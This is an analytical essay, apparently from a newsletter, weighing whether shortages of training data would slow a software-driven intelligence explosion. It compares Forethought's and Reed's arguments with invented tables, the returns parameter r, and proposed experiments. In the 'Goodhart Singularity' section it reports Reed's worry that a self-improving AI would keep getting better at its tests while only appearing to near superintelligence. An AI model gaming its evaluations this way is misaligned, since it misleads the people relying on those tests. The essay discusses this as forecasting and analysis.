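Forethought expects AI's disadvantage in adopting new methods to shrink as AI becomes able to learn from fewer examples. AI should eventually adopt new methods better than people do, because thousands of copies can practice at once, while a person needs years to build up experience.

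A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that research taste has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning from little data. If so, an intelligence explosion might need humanlike learning before it could begin, yet Forethought expects the explosion to produce that learning. Forethought partly answers this in its footnotes. People would continue to do the parts of research for which there is little data, and without people, AI could get by with constant testing and a lot of extra computation. This explains how AI could match human researchers at first, but it is less convincing about how AI would keep up after its own inventions had made its training out of date.

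### Is the handicap equal at every stage?

Forethought gives an example in which AI would take 4 months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and 1 more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made both steps 50% longer, they would take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second step would still be four times as fast.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the kind of delay. The table starts with steps that each take half as long as the one before, then adds three kinds of delay. The numbers are invented, and times are in months.

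| Delay from data | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.75 |
| 50% at every step | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 11.6 |
| One extra month at every step | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 12.75 |
| 1.5 times as long at first, with the multiplier doubling at every step | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 30 |

Forethought's conclusion holds in the second row. In the third, the steps get shorter but never take less than a month. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, thinks such a minimum is very likely. If each step has a minimum length and raises ability by a fixed percentage, progress eventually becomes exponential. Growth could still be very fast, but its rate would stop rising. Large training runs already take three months or more, and waiting for the results of real experiments could also set a minimum.

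The last row could apply if data became harder to make the further AI got beyond human experts, for instance because mistakes became harder to detect. Forethought also considers the opposite possibility, that progress would accelerate more than expected once AI passed the ceiling. This might happen if quality has been getting steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, because that difficulty would already have slowed past progress and might then end. Nobody has measured which possibility is closer to the truth.

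The fourth premise also assumes that the steps would have become shorter without data problems. Researchers judge this with a number called *r*, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

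Those estimates come from a time when people were supplying better and better data. If a share *s* of the past gains came from human expertise that later runs out, the remaining return is

r × (1 − s)

An *r* of 1.2 falls below 1 if *s* exceeds 17%, and an *r* of 1.9 does if *s* exceeds 47%. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because AI could still improve its data in other ways, and data may have mattered less in those three areas than it does for language models. Still, losing a source of past gains could prevent acceleration altogether, while an equal delay at every step could not.

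Forethought accepts a similar argument about compute. Some improvements only help in larger training runs, so software might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve *r*, to between 0.6 and 0.95. Forethought counts this as a compute problem, but it would hold a developer back however it was classified.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the feedback from AI to AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. They roughly calculate that this would require a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make research at least 15% more productive. The current figure is about 9%, though it appears to be rising.

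### Do learning algorithms transfer?

Forethought's third phase depends on AI researchers finding a way for AI to learn new jobs from about as little data as people need. They might improve training from scratch, learning from context, or the use of synthetic data based on a few real examples, or find an entirely new approach. Forethought is unsure that better training from scratch would be enough, but expects some combination of these approaches to work.

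The AI systems doing the research would develop these methods mostly on digital tasks, so the methods would have to transfer to other kinds of work. Forethought's examples of such transfer are AlphaZero's learning method, the transformer and the human brain, which evolved for hunting on the savanna but can learn string theory. The brain can do this even though evolution never tested it on physics, and AI companies could deliberately look for methods that transfer.

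The first two examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will work there with little data, which the third phase requires. AlphaZero's method transferred between games whose rules a computer can simulate perfectly, and transformers usually need a great deal of data in each new field. The human brain is better evidence, because people learn very different jobs from modest amounts of experience. However, people designed writing, mathematics and most modern jobs, so these may suit the brain unusually well.

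Reed doubts that researchers in a data center could tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems for testing. Forethought answers that digital tasks are already extremely varied. Researchers could develop a method on coding and mathematics, then test it on accounting software, government computer systems and online games. This seems convincing for office work but less so for nursing or plumbing, because none of those tests involve touch or physical materials.

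### 300 years of experience in four months

Forethought's 1,000 recorded workers per job would produce about 333 years of experience in four months. If people need three years to learn the job, an AI 100 times less efficient than a person would still have roughly enough data. A problem that comes up once in ten years of work would appear about 33 times in the recordings. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million workers, which is a large but possible project.

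But no recording would last longer than four months, so the recordings couldn't show how a hiring decision turned out two years later. Recordings made from June to September would miss most of the US tax season. Company records could fill some of these gaps. The workers would also mostly avoid beginners' mistakes, so AI would still need practice to learn how to recover from its own.

Reed gives Transformer the example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Even if every employee wore a camera, explained their work and answered the AI's questions, developers would need months of data to begin, and Reed expects the first attempt to fail. Repeated attempts could add several years. McIntyre thinks such recordings are too unstructured for current training methods. Forethought could reply that AI would have much better methods by then, but developers would still have to find out what the first recordings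 had missed.

Companies might also refuse to share their data even when they would all gain by sharing it. In an example from Forethought's footnotes, three companies in the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise to $9. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company would get $4 of that because it held the only missing data. The two sellers would share the remaining $1, half of what they earned before. If all three sold and divided the $9, at least one would get $3 or less and would have earned more by refusing to sell.

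Forethought thinks competition would usually overcome such refusals, because companies that used AI would pressure the rest. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. A year allows only three rounds of four-month recordings, so the guess depends on getting useful results almost immediately.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed thinks an AI improving itself in an isolated data center would keep getting better at its tests and would falsely appear to be approaching superintelligence.

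The argument starts from Reed's view that each ability needs its own practice, so better sample efficiency can't help where there is no relevant data. Reed doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most. Simulations can't replace the missing data either, because nobody knows how to score a task they don't yet understand.

To show how large the gap is, Reed asks how AI would have learned to code if the internet had never existed, and guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the data. Reed argues that most jobs are in that position now. The comparison probably overstates the work required. A model that learns accounting today can already read, calculate and use a computer, so it needs far less new data than a model that starts with nothing.

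Reed also describes spending weeks planning for *Twilight Imperium*, a complex board game that lasts about 12 hours, only to find the plans useless within minutes. This illustrates why planning can't replace playing against real opponents. But a quick learner could adapt after a few games, and many copies of an AI could play at the same time. If AI needs only a little real experience, it may not be delayed for long.

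The two essays therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Reed mainly argues against the idea that an AI could master everything in isolation, and Forethought agrees that AI would have to collect real-world data after the explosion. They disagree about how much data it would need and how many rounds of trial and error. Transformer reports that one side in the wider debate expects AI to begin transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the other expects this to take perhaps 5 or 20 years, or longer.

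In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI research can accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so. A shortage of data could hold back most kinds of work even as AI became much better at improving algorithms. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not be enough in fields that have no reliable way to score an answer. Chan and colleagues expect data to matter more in biology, where real-world feedback is slow and expensive, than in AI research, where AI can often test a change quickly.

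### Google DeepMind's assessment

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, consider what might slow progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as more capable than large organizations of people. They think data may be "a friction but not a fundamental blocker."

More computation can provide more training data in several ways. Models can use extra computation to improve their own answers and then train on the results, much as AlphaZero learned from its own searches. They can also train in simulations or on conversations with millions of users.

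This conclusion applies only if progress comes mainly from larger models and more computation, and if developers can increase data generation at a similar pace. It also assumes that AGI already exists, so it is evidence about Forethought's later phases and doesn't show that developers have enough data to reach AGI.

Genewein and colleagues list two other possible obstacles that partly support Reed. Self-improvement could stall for lack of a fast, reliable way to evaluate general ability beyond the human level. Models trained on human ideas may also be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. The researchers doubt, for example, that a model trained only on science from before Newton could develop general relativity. Even if AI came up with new physical concepts, it would have to test them in the real world, where some experiments can't be hurried.

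### Evidence that would favor each side

These observations would help to distinguish between the two views:

| What to measure | Result that favors Forethought | Result that favors Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Real examples needed to learn an unfamiliar job | The number falls sharply with each new model | The number stays about the same |
| Test scores and results at work | They improve together | Only test scores improve |
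| Timing of new abilities | AI masters many jobs soon after it gets a little data | AI masters each job only after long use in that field |

Researchers could also measure the paradigm tax by teaching a model two methods of similar difficulty, one that people have written about extensively and one that AI has just invented, and comparing how well the model uses them. If it used the older method much better, and the gap stayed the same in later models, the tax would be a lasting problem. A shrinking gap would support Forethought's view.

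Companies could report how long each round of improvement takes, as Ord recommends, to show whether progress was still accelerating. They would need to report many rounds, because *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations don't imply sustained acceleration.

Researchers also need to know how much past progress came from data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose experiments to isolate its role. One is to train models with old and new methods on both old and new data. If the new data accounted for most of the improvement, estimates of *r* based on past progress would be a poor guide to what AI could achieve after human expertise ran out.
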